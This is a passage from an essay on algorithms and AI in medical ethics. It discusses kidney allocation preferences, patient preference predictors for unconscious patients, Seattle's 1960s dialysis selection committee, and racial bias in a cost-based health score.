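These results show that the preference is stable, but it may still come largely from training, which could instil a principle and the arguments for it together. A better test would compare the same model before and after its developers adjusted it, which the study did not do. Even a clear result would not settle whether the principle is right, since a model can be trained to follow a right principle. But a hospital could learn from it who had chosen the principle, and a software company has no obvious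 authority to make that choice for transplant patients.

Majority opinion cannot settle which of these possibilities is correct. A model trained to copy the majority would agree with it perfectly, whether the majority was right or not. The majority's answers also conflict with the principle that best supports them, which is that people should bear the consequences of risks they knowingly took. About 62% of people gave the kidney to Patient A even when Patient B could not have known the risk, had stopped, and would do just as well after a transplant. Under that principle, Patient B should not be penalised. The models agreed with a sizeable minority of people, and it would be odd to call that minority mistaken just because it was outvoted.

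### Learning people's preferences and correcting them

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg proposed a different kind of machine, which would start from people's own moral views and then remove their mistakes. They describe a surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Their method has these steps:

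1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists consider important.
3. Ask new participants whether they accept the edited list.
4. Present pairs of patients in which the features conflict, such as a longer life expectancy against more dependants, and ask who should get the kidney.
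5. Use machine learning to find a model that predicts each person's choices.
6. Adjust the model to predict what that person would say if informed, unconfused and unbiased.

They call the method a hybrid because people supply the morally relevant categories and the computer learns how each person combines them. A system that learned from raw descriptions alone would need far more data, and might predict verdicts without revealing recognisable reasons for them. In early surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all said that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. Most also wanted to count smoking, drinking and drug abuse, including any before the diagnosis. Participants disagreed about whether to count criminal records and dependants.

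For the last step, the researchers would hide race and similar traits from participants and check whether other details, such as a postcode, reintroduced the bias. To correct for ignorance, they would give people more information and measure how their choices changed. To detect confusion, they would show some people three differences between patients and others nine.

The surgeon would still decide. A model trained on hundreds of his past choices would predict what he would probably say if he were rested and well informed. If the prediction differed from his judgement, he would have reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the corrected answer is evidence of what is morally right.

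Deciding what counts as a mistake is the difficult part. The researchers might want to know whether people would still count Patient B's smoking against a transplant if they knew more. They could teach participants how much smoking damages the kidneys, or how someone like Joe comes to smoke. Both kinds of information are relevant, and they could push the answers in opposite directions. Whoever chooses the lesson influences the result, so the correction, like the survey, builds a human moral judgement into the machine.

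### Answers that change from day to day

The method also assumes that people have settled preferences to correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and several colleagues have since tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which reappeared in every session with the patients and their features reordered. On pairs that nearly everyone decided the same way, people repeated their own answers about 99% of the time in the second of the two experiments. On controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second experiment never changed an answer.

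Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found changes of 6% to 20%, with more in the harder cases. Both teams used a standard formula to describe each person's choices:

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

A hypothetical participant gives each extra year of life a weight of 0.1 and each dependent child a weight of 0.4. Patient A would gain ten more years than Patient B, but Patient B has two more children. The sum is 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the formula predicts that this participant will choose Patient A about 55% of the time. A sum near zero means a close call, and people changed their answers most in close calls. The formula adds the features up, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that moral considerations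 rarely combine so neatly. For example, having five children may count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has been convicted of abusing a child.

Carelessness does not explain the changes well. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual choice. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether dependants should matter.

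Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow a participant's earlier preference about who should get a kidney, the later one, an average or none of these. They think the answer depends on why the participant's preference changed. A hospital should ignore a change that comes from tiredness, but it should probably follow one that comes from better reasoning. The choices alone look the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the participant for reasons and judge whether they are good ones.

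### What a high rating for moral advice measures

Other researchers have asked whether people think machine advice is good, rather than whether it matches their own choices. Hosseini and colleagues cite three such studies as evidence that people perceive language models' moral advice as better than that of professional ethicists, but the studies made different comparisons. Howe and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) used a moral version of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Dillion and colleagues (2025) reported that a model rivals an expert ethicist in "perceived moral expertise".

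The word "perceived" matters because a rating records how good a piece of advice seems to the person reading it, and clear, considerate writing can make advice seem good. How advice seems matters to a hospital because staff and patients may ignore advice they do not respect. But the rating does not show that the recommendation was right, that the adviser would have changed it if the facts had been different, or that anyone takes responsibility for it.

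The kidney study shows how a doctor's rating of a model's advice could mislead. A doctor might agree with a model's careful explanation that Patient B is responsible for the damage, and so trust the recommendation that follows. That recommendation would usually be a lottery, which more than two-thirds of the people surveyed did not choose. Hosseini and colleagues worry about this false confidence, where agreement on the first step hides disagreement on the second. A doctor who noticed the lottery and gave the advice a low rating would not have shown that it was wrong either.

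### When a few models answer for everyone

Each model in the kidney study was fairly predictable. The researchers ran every case ten times with a setting that encourages varied answers, and the typical configuration still gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. Choosing ratings at random would have produced 14% or 20%. People can be just as predictable, but this is less worrying in a surgeon, who decides for her own patients, than in a model that could advise thousands of surgeons.

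That would make decisions more consistent for patients, and some of the disagreement it would remove is just noise. Boerstler and colleagues modelled each participant's choices and compared the models over every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, models of two different people agreed on about 73% of pairs on average, and models of the same person from two sessions agreed on only about 80%.

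The rest of the disagreement is worth keeping. Informed people acting in good faith can differ about whether smoking should count against a patient, and when surgeons differ, a colleague or a committee can ask them why. If a hundred hospitals rely on the same model, a patient who seeks a second opinion will get the same answer, and if the model is wrong, no hospital will be doing anything different that might reveal the mistake.

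A public body could also impose one rule, such as a lottery, on every hospital, but it could hear from patients and doctors first, publish the rule and change it if people raised good objections. A model's advice could introduce the same rule without anyone having decided to adopt it, and a change of supplier could reverse it. GPT-5.5 chose at random in all 90 trials in which the researchers examined its reasoning, whereas Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A. A hospital that switched from GPT-5.5 to Llama 4 Scout to save money would also change its policy on patients who smoked.

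Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method could avoid some of this, because it begins with a separate model for each person. A surgeon could see how many colleagues would decide differently, and which features of the patients explained the difference. That information is lost if the hospital combines the models into one and shows the surgeon only the recommended patient. A narrow result for Patient A would then look like a settled answer, even if nearly half of the surgeon's colleagues would have given the kidney to Patient B.

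## Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

An unconscious patient cannot tell her doctors whether she wants a ventilator. If she left no instructions and named nobody to decide for her, most American states direct the doctors to a surrogate, chosen from a ranked list of relatives. Under the usual standard, which lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgement, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. A daughter should agree to dialysis for her comatose mother if her mother would have agreed, even if the daughter would refuse it for herself. If nobody can tell what the mother would have wanted, the daughter and the doctors go by the mother's best interests, meaning whatever would do most for her welfare.

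*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and a moral claim, that doctors ought to do what she would have decided. Several bioethicists have proposed software, known as a patient preference predictor, to answer the factual question.

### How often surrogates are right

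Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether her surrogate guessed correctly, so they test pairs of patients and surrogates in advance. They might ask a patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped during a long coma, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have chosen, and several studies found that physicians were less accurate than either group.

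Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) collected studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment. Median agreement in those studies was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%.

These percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) put four stroke scenarios to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 76.5% of the time. In the easiest scenario, about a clot-dissolving drug, they were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. The study also measured agreement using kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and found values from −0.02 to 0.18.

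The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. A 1994 study of 50 pairs linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. The 2006 review found no such benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites research on couples in which planning ahead did not predict how well people knew their partner's wishes. Surrogates' own preferences may be part of the problem. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), surrogates believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

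### From a simple rule to a model of one person

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple predictor that used no information about the individual patient. Polls suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and do not want it otherwise. The researchers applied that rule to every patient in the scenarios that had suitable data. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers left out.

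Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller version in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion and similar characteristics, their health, values and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various invented situations.
2. A statistical model finds which characteristics go with which wishes, and how strongly.
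3. When a patient cannot decide, a doctor compares her characteristics and her medical situation with the survey data.
4. The model estimates the probability that she would want the treatment.

Critics objected that a patient's age and religion are not her reasons for wanting anything. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version of the predictor that would use a language model. Developers would further train an existing model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, questionnaires, interviews and health records, ideally with permission she gave while she was well. A doctor would then describe her condition and ask the model what she would choose.

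The model could also point to evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example in which the model cites a 1990 email from a man called John about a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

### What researchers have tested

The personalised version has not been tested in practice. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The tests of 2025 and 2026 involved simpler systems, and only some used real people's choices about their own care.

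The largest study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The best average accuracy, on people left out of the training data, was 70.6%. That is only slightly above the 68% in the old review, and the samples and questions differ. All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, which is a more useful comparison.

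Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested something closer to a personal adviser with 15 volunteers aged 41 to 68. Each volunteer told GPT-4o, a language model, what they valued and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They decided whether they would want CPR in five scenarios, saw the model's recommendation after each decision and gave it feedback for the next. The paper reports 86.7% agreement, or 65 of 75 decisions. In nine of those 65, the volunteer first chose the opposite, then accepted the model's recommendation. The model matched the volunteers' first choices in 56 of 75, about 75%.

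Other researchers tested GPT-4 on simulated patients, whose choices they generated from real patients' answers. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, simulated 50 cancer patients choosing between treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of a patient's new choices after seeing 28 earlier ones, but only 53% after seeing five, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) simulated 605 kidney patients deciding which transplant to accept. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Because it did so well after a single example, it may have relied mostly on what kidney patients in general prefer. Real patients may also be harder to predict than simulated ones, whose choices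 follow a formula.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models easily learn an individual's values. Language models that saw 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney predicted that person's other decisions little or no better than they did without the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% correctly, or 76% when people could also remain undecided. The examples therefore contained information that the language models failed to use, although the decisions were about strangers rather than the person's own care.

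Testing a predictor on unconscious patients is much harder. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project that was still at the conceptual stage at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Its researcher hopes to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives already do. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. Earp and colleagues point out that even the patient's answer may not show whether the prediction was right, because a serious illness can change what someone wants.

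### One hundred decisions

Suppose a hospital faces 100 yes-or-no decisions about life support, and surrogates would be right in 68 and a predictor in 75. These totals do not show how often the two would disagree, which depends on how many patients both would get wrong.

| | If their errors are unrelated | If they often share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 51 | 60 |
| Only the predictor right | 24 | 15 |
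| Only the surrogate right | 17 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 17 |
| Predictor right when they disagree | 24 of 41 (59%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

If the hospital switched from surrogates to the predictor, seven more patients would get what they would have chosen. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the surrogates', 24 patients would do better and 17 would do worse because the hospital ignored a relative who knew what they wanted.

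A wife who disagrees with the predictor would have to accept that when it contradicts a family, it is right about six times in ten. She would probably never find out whether it was wrong in her case. She could reasonably ask the hospital to look at her evidence first. If her husband told her last month that he wanted every possible treatment, an average for all families is a poor guide to whether she is right.

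The patients whose wishes a program predicts wrongly may also have something in common. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A program that predicted refusal for everyone would be right 75% of the time but wrong about everyone who wanted to be kept alive.

More detailed data could reduce this problem but might introduce another. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this difference partly to culture and partly to a history of mistrust. A predictor trained on those orders could not determine whether a patient declined one because she wanted to live as long as possible or because she feared that doctors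 would neglect her if she signed.

Counting correct decisions also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 24 patients who gain are spared treatment they would have refused, and all 17 who lose die although they wanted treatment. Someone who thinks the second mistake is one and a half times as bad as the first would count the losses as 25.5 (17 × 1.5) against gains of 24, and would keep the surrogates even though they are less accurate. How much weight to give each mistake is a value judgement, and the hospital cannot settle it for everyone by collecting more data about patients' wishes.

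### Whether a forecast respects the patient

Some critics would object even to a predictor that was always right. Starke and the bioethicist Ralf Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding her personal reasons, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues reply that a family who wants to respect a patient's autonomy is better off knowing whether he would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. They add that the low accuracy of surrogates suggests that relatives often do not understand the patient's reasons either.

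The reply is convincing when the model produces something like John's email, because his family can read it, check that he wrote it and ask whether he meant it. How the software found it then hardly matters. The reply is less convincing when the model produces only a probability, because his family then has none of John's own reasons to consider. In that case, the personalised version is open to the same objection as the population version.

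A speaker at the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law's 2025 conference raised a different objection, that autonomy involves more than getting what one prefers, because people also decide which of their preferences they want to live by. A model trained on a man's messages might learn that he craves cigarettes but miss that he wishes he didn't. Once he is unconscious, neither the model nor his wife can decide for him which preference to live by, so the objection applies to human surrogates too. Using the predictor earlier could help meet this objection. Several commentators suggest having it draft an advance directive, a document in which people record their treatment wishes, which the person could correct while still well. The hospital would then also have the person's own decision instead of a forecast. But the nine changes of mind among Sim and colleagues' volunteers suggest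 that the draft could influence the wishes it was supposed to record.

A patient's past words may also be a poor guide to their wishes, or perhaps should not settle the matter. People present themselves selectively on social media. Zack argued in print for benefiting the most people but often favoured his own family, so a model trained on his papers might predict a choice he would never have made. Wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues reasonably answer the concern about accuracy by noting that relatives rely on old conversations too, and that a predictor could include material from recent weeks.

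Predicting a patient's wishes does not help when those wishes are clear but the patient's condition makes others doubt that they should follow them. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a study in which 5,965 people read invented cases about seriously ill older adults. When the patient's directive asked for life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended that the surrogate choose it in 66.3% of cases without dementia but only 41.0% of cases with dementia, even though the directive was the same. Some participants may have thought that the patient had not foreseen dementia, and others that treatment would no longer do the patient any good. A better forecast might answer the first doubt, but it cannot answer the second, which is about the moral claim in substituted judgement.

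### What relatives do besides forecasting

Shalowitz and colleagues list four reasons for asking the family to decide. Relatives have a place in the patient's life that deserves respect, deciding may comfort them, they know the patient's wishes, and patients often want them to decide. Only the third reason depends on how accurately relatives can predict what the patient would want. A husband of 40 years who learns that a computer chose his wife's treatment may feel shut out of her death, even if he agrees with the choice.

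Deciding for a patient is also often very stressful, according to Earp and colleagues, because a relative may feel solely responsible for a life-or-death guess. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues found that the few direct studies did not show whether deciding does relatives more good or more harm overall. In *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, Gong, Sui and colleagues (2026) enrolled 336 relatives at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, to predict which of them would strongly regret their decisions six months later.

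A predictor could reassure a son who already thinks his mother would refuse treatment. But if its prediction contradicts his view, it could make his position worse, as some of the papers that Benzinger and colleagues reviewed warn. He would have to go against either his memory of her or a machine that the hospital trusts. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, a commentary in Bioethics Today, argues that if the predictor proves very accurate, families and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it, and so lose the freedom to do what they think is best for the patient.

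Patients seem to disagree about how much the family should decide. Surveys suggest that most people care more about receiving the treatment they would choose than about sparing their relatives stress, which favours an accurate predictor. But many also want their relatives to decide. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) pooled four studies and found that about 54% of patients preferred this, with an uncertainty interval of 17% to 90%. Excluding one study that reported 2% raised the estimate to 71%. The average is too uncertain to justify one rule for everybody.

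Shalowitz and colleagues suggested three ways to use a predictor. Relatives could consult it and still decide, it could replace them, or people could choose in advance between a relative and the predictor. Letting people choose in advance fits the evidence best, since a man who trusts his wife's judgement more than any forecast can say so. But many people never fill in a form, and for them it seems safer to let relatives consult the predictor and keep the decision. Relying on the predictor more heavily is easiest to justify when a patient has no relatives or friends, because no family loses its role and the decision would otherwise fall to a stranger who knows nothing about her.

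### Which part the predictor takes over

A working predictor would take over the factual part of substituted judgement, which is forecasting what the patient would want. The moral claim that doctors should follow the patient's wishes comes from outside the software. Doctors who rejected that claim could use the same forecast differently. For example, Weissglass and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predicted preferences to help decide what is in the patient's best interests.

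Even the forecast depends on a choice about what to predict. A team of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who set out to build a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they soon had difficulty making that choice. They could train it on the resuscitation instructions in patients' records, or on what patients would have wanted those instructions to be. The records are easier to obtain, but they include cases in which a doctor never asked the patient, and a model trained on them would learn from those cases too.

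The accuracy of Sim and colleagues' model depends on which answer counts as what a volunteer wanted. It was 75% for the first answer and 87% for the answer given after reading the model's reasons. Substituted judgement requires the decision the patient would have made, but does not specify how long she would have thought about it or whom she would have talked to first. If she never considered life in a coma, there may be no fact about what she would have decided. The predictor would still give a percentage, but it would describe people like her, and her doctors and family would have to decide whether to treat it as her wish.

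## The committee that chose dialysis patients in Seattle

From 1961 to 1971, a committee of volunteers in Seattle chose which patients with kidney failure would get treatment on an artificial kidney machine. The city had more suitable patients than places, and a patient without a place could expect to die within weeks. The committee had no formula and almost no instructions. Its decisions give defenders of algorithms one of their best arguments, because they show how well-meaning people chose with only their consciences to guide them.

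### How the committee chose

A dialysis machine cleans the blood outside the body. Until 1960 doctors could use one only for short illnesses, because each session destroyed an artery and a vein, as Sanford explains in *What Scribner Wrought* (2010). Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, then designed a tube that stayed in the patient's arm, so nurses could reconnect the machine for each session. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients.

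The county medical society appointed seven unpaid members: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in the Life magazine article *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*. The members kept their names secret and chose not to learn the patients' names. One of the two kidney specialists who briefed them later said that there were no guidelines and that the doctors had "really dumped it on them".

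A panel of doctors first screened the patients for people who had no other serious illness and seemed strong and mature enough for the treatment. The doctors also advised the committee to refuse children and anyone over 45. Blagg (1985), who was the centre's director at the time of writing, gives the age range as 20 to 40 in *Chronic renal failure*. Some of the doctors' reasons were medical. Older patients often developed other illnesses, and nobody knew whether a child could grow on the restricted diet. But the doctors also thought that accepting children would mean rejecting parents who had children of their own. The committee therefore received a view about whose life should come first as part of its medical briefing.

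The committee then limited places to residents of Washington State, because their taxes had helped to pay for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary. The rule excluded the first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. For everyone else, the members agreed to consider age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation, future potential and references, but they did not settle how much each should count.

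Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories, so the wording is approximate. They had two places and five candidates.

| Candidate | What members said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Housewife from Walla Walla, two children | Her husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle | Not chosen |
| Chemist and accountant | Both were well educated and still working, but had provided for their families | Neither chosen |
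| Small businessman, three children | His church work suggested good character | Chosen |
| Aircraft worker, six children | He was too ill to work, but his employer would help him return | Chosen |

The state official objected that the committee might be penalising people for having provided for their families. The labour leader thought that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six, and the surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that.

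The surgeon saw moral strength in the businessman's church work, and the housewife thought it would help him keep to the treatment. The lawyer remarked that it would also help him endure a lingering death, which if anything was a reason to give the place to someone else. Researchers could eventually have checked the housewife's prediction against the records of churchgoing patients, but records could not settle whether the committee should count virtue, which the surgeon came closer to rewarding.

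Money also affected who got treatment. Treatment cost $15,000 a year, and according to Sanford the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The small town of Shelton held bake sales and pancake breakfasts to raise $30,000 for a young milkman, who got a place. A war veteran who did not want his neighbours' charity withdrew his application.

### The case against judging social worth

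David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a 1967 law review article. Sanford quotes their charge that it measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system" that would count against creative nonconformists. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer who lived alone in a cabin beside Walden Pond, had no wife, children or steady job.

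Other dialysis programmes made similar judgements. *The 50th Anniversary of the Implementation of PL 92-603* (2023) quotes a member of one that copied Seattle's anonymous committee and openly discussed candidates' social worth. One night it turned down a 19-year-old music student and gave the place to a 29-year-old salesman who had two small boys and a wife who was a nurse and willing to help. In London, a doctor called Shaldon ran an early programme without such a committee. According to the *Harveian Oration 2025*, he later said the people best suited to dialysis had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income.

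These traits may have helped patients cope with dialysis, and a nurse in the family would be useful. But a rule that favours people with helpful spouses also favours people who fit a conventional idea of a good life, and committee members could not easily tell whether they were judging a patient's ability to cope or approving of how the patient lived.

The committee may also have been wrong about who would cope. In 1964 a 15-year-old girl who had failed to get an outpatient place became Seattle's first home dialysis patient. In 1967 a shortage of money forced the Seattle centre to train all its patients to run their own machines at home. Blagg reports that patients of average or below-average intelligence did this as well as more intelligent ones. This evidence is limited because all of them had already passed some selection, but it gives little support to treating education as a sign of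 a reliable patient.

Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that the doctors could choose patients freely while dialysis was experimental, but argued that once it was an established treatment, justice required an open and fair procedure. They looked at old murder trials in which people in an overcrowded lifeboat had killed some of the others to save the rest. American courts and commentators had suggested that drawing lots might be fair in such a case. Sanders and Dukeminier did not know which method was best for dialysis, but they preferred any of the alternatives they considered to comparing candidates' worth case by case.

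The Seattle members had discussed drawing straws at their first meeting, and the surgeon almost voted for it. A lottery would have given Thoreau the same chance as the salesman, but it would also have ignored the aircraft worker's six children, so choosing by lottery is a moral choice too. Most of the language models made that choice in the kidney cases.

### How dialysis stopped being scarce

The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could pay to treat every suitable patient doctors referred. The following year Congress extended Medicare to people with permanent kidney failure. Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, explains that the law treated these patients as disabled and covered workers insured under social security, their spouses and their dependent children, who together made up more than 90%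 of the population.

Congress did not reach this result by carefully comparing diseases. Sanford reports a former Senate staff member's account of the final negotiations, in which the House refused Senator Russell Long's plan to cover prescription drugs. About an hour later, Long told the House chairman that since he had not been given drug coverage, he had to have kidney coverage. The result ended the choice between dialysis patients but favoured their disease over others. Congress had no comparable programme for people dying of other organ failures, and later attempts to create one for AIDS or for other transplants failed.

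Medicare coverage also changed who received dialysis. According to the National Academies' *The Patient Population*, Americans on dialysis before 1973 were disproportionately white, middle-class, well-educated men. Once Medicare paid, the proportions of women and racial minorities rose, and patients came to resemble the general population more closely. These national figures do not isolate the effect of committees, because doctors' referrals, medical criteria and patients' ability to pay also influenced who got treatment. They do show that a system of human decisions had left many people out, although Medicare's money brought them in rather than a better way of judging patients.

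### How well people predict

A defender of algorithms can add evidence from many studies to the story of Seattle. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about people's health and behaviour. Each study compared predictions that people such as doctors or psychologists made using their own judgement with predictions of the same kind of outcome from a fixed procedure, such as a statistical formula. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies the two were about equal.

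Experience did not remove the difference. People did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. The housewife on the Seattle committee wished she could meet the candidates, and thought it was hard to judge from a sheet of paper whether a man could endure the treatment. Meeting them might have increased her confidence without improving her judgement.

People also disagree when they judge the same material. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose slides of breast tissue. Their diagnoses matched an expert panel's about 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline abnormality. The pathologists were answering questions of fact. In the kidney experiments, where people made moral choices between patients, many changed their own answers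 from one day to the next.

A patient's file may be biased before anyone reads it. Alexander noticed that each candidate's own doctor wrote the case history, and that some doctors wrote better than others. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched more than 40,000 medical notes from Chicago for words such as "noncompliant" and "agitated". Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one such word in their notes, after the researchers adjusted for differences in health and social circumstances.

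Such words can affect who gets a kidney. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* describes how racial minorities and poorer patients have persistently had worse access to transplants. It warns that requiring candidates to have followed medical advice could widen these disparities, because whether patients take tablets as prescribed depends partly on the tablets' cost and side effects and on whether they trust the doctor. A committee might see missed tablets as a sign of bad character, but a formula that only counted them could still put the same patients at the bottom of the list.

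The evidence from Grove and colleagues is strongest where people agree on the outcome and can later check it, as with survival on dialysis. A formula might well have predicted survival better than seven local citizens could, although in 1962 there were hardly any earlier patients to base one on. But the studies compared predictions, and much of the argument in Seattle was about which considerations should matter more. If a formula had correctly predicted that the chemist would live 12 years on dialysis and the aircraft worker eight, the committee would still have had to decide whether the chemist's four extra years mattered more than the needs of the aircraft worker's six children.

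Consistency has the same limitation. An invented score could reflect the committee's preferences by giving two points for each child, three for church attendance and three for a job to return to. The businessman would get 12 points and the aircraft worker at least 15. Thoreau would get none at any hospital that used the score. The score would remove the luck of which members spoke first or whose doctor wrote well, but Sanders and Dukeminier's objection would apply equally to it.

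### Whether computers would ration more justly

In *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, Segal argues that algorithms could share out scarce care more fairly than doctors do. In his main example, two patients reach an emergency department together. One may be having a stroke, and the other may be bleeding inside the skull after a car crash. The department treats the most urgent case first, but that rule does not determine which patient to scan first.

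Segal sees several problems with leaving this to doctors. They may disagree about the two patients' prospects, or exaggerate how ill their own patient is. They feel a duty to the person in front of them, which can work against a patient they have never met. They also find it hard to tell someone face to face that another patient came first, so most people never learn that rationing affected their care. An algorithm would make the same forecast whichever doctor saw the patient, and could update it as new results arrived. It could also notify patients of the rationing and give them a set procedure for appeal.

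This is a good argument for consistency, and Segal limits it sensibly. He does not defend any particular principle of fairness, and he thinks hospitals should wait until the technology has matured. But separating the principle from its application is harder than he suggests. Even with an accurate forecast, whoever programs the algorithm has to decide whether a likely loss of speech is more urgent than a smaller chance of death, and will probably decide this long before either patient arrives.

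The benefit of openness comes from publishing the rule, not from using a computer to apply it. A hospital could publish a rule that doctors apply by hand, and several states have kept their home care formulas secret. A doctor's loyalty to her own patient can produce unfair results when one doctor argues more skilfully than another, but it also gives her a reason to check the patient's chart for errors.

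### The score that used cost in place of need

The best-known counterexample to the claim that algorithms are fairer is the commercial score that used spending as a stand-in for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large teaching hospital, which was looking for patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race, and the hospital automatically identified those in the top 3% for the programme.

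The score predicted cost accurately, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. At the programme's threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the score automatically identified. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had had equal chances of being identified.

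The researchers then trained three versions of the algorithm on the same data to predict total cost, avoidable cost, and the number of active chronic conditions. Each version predicted its own target reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions. Which version to use depended on whether the hospital wanted the programme to save money or to reach the sickest people.

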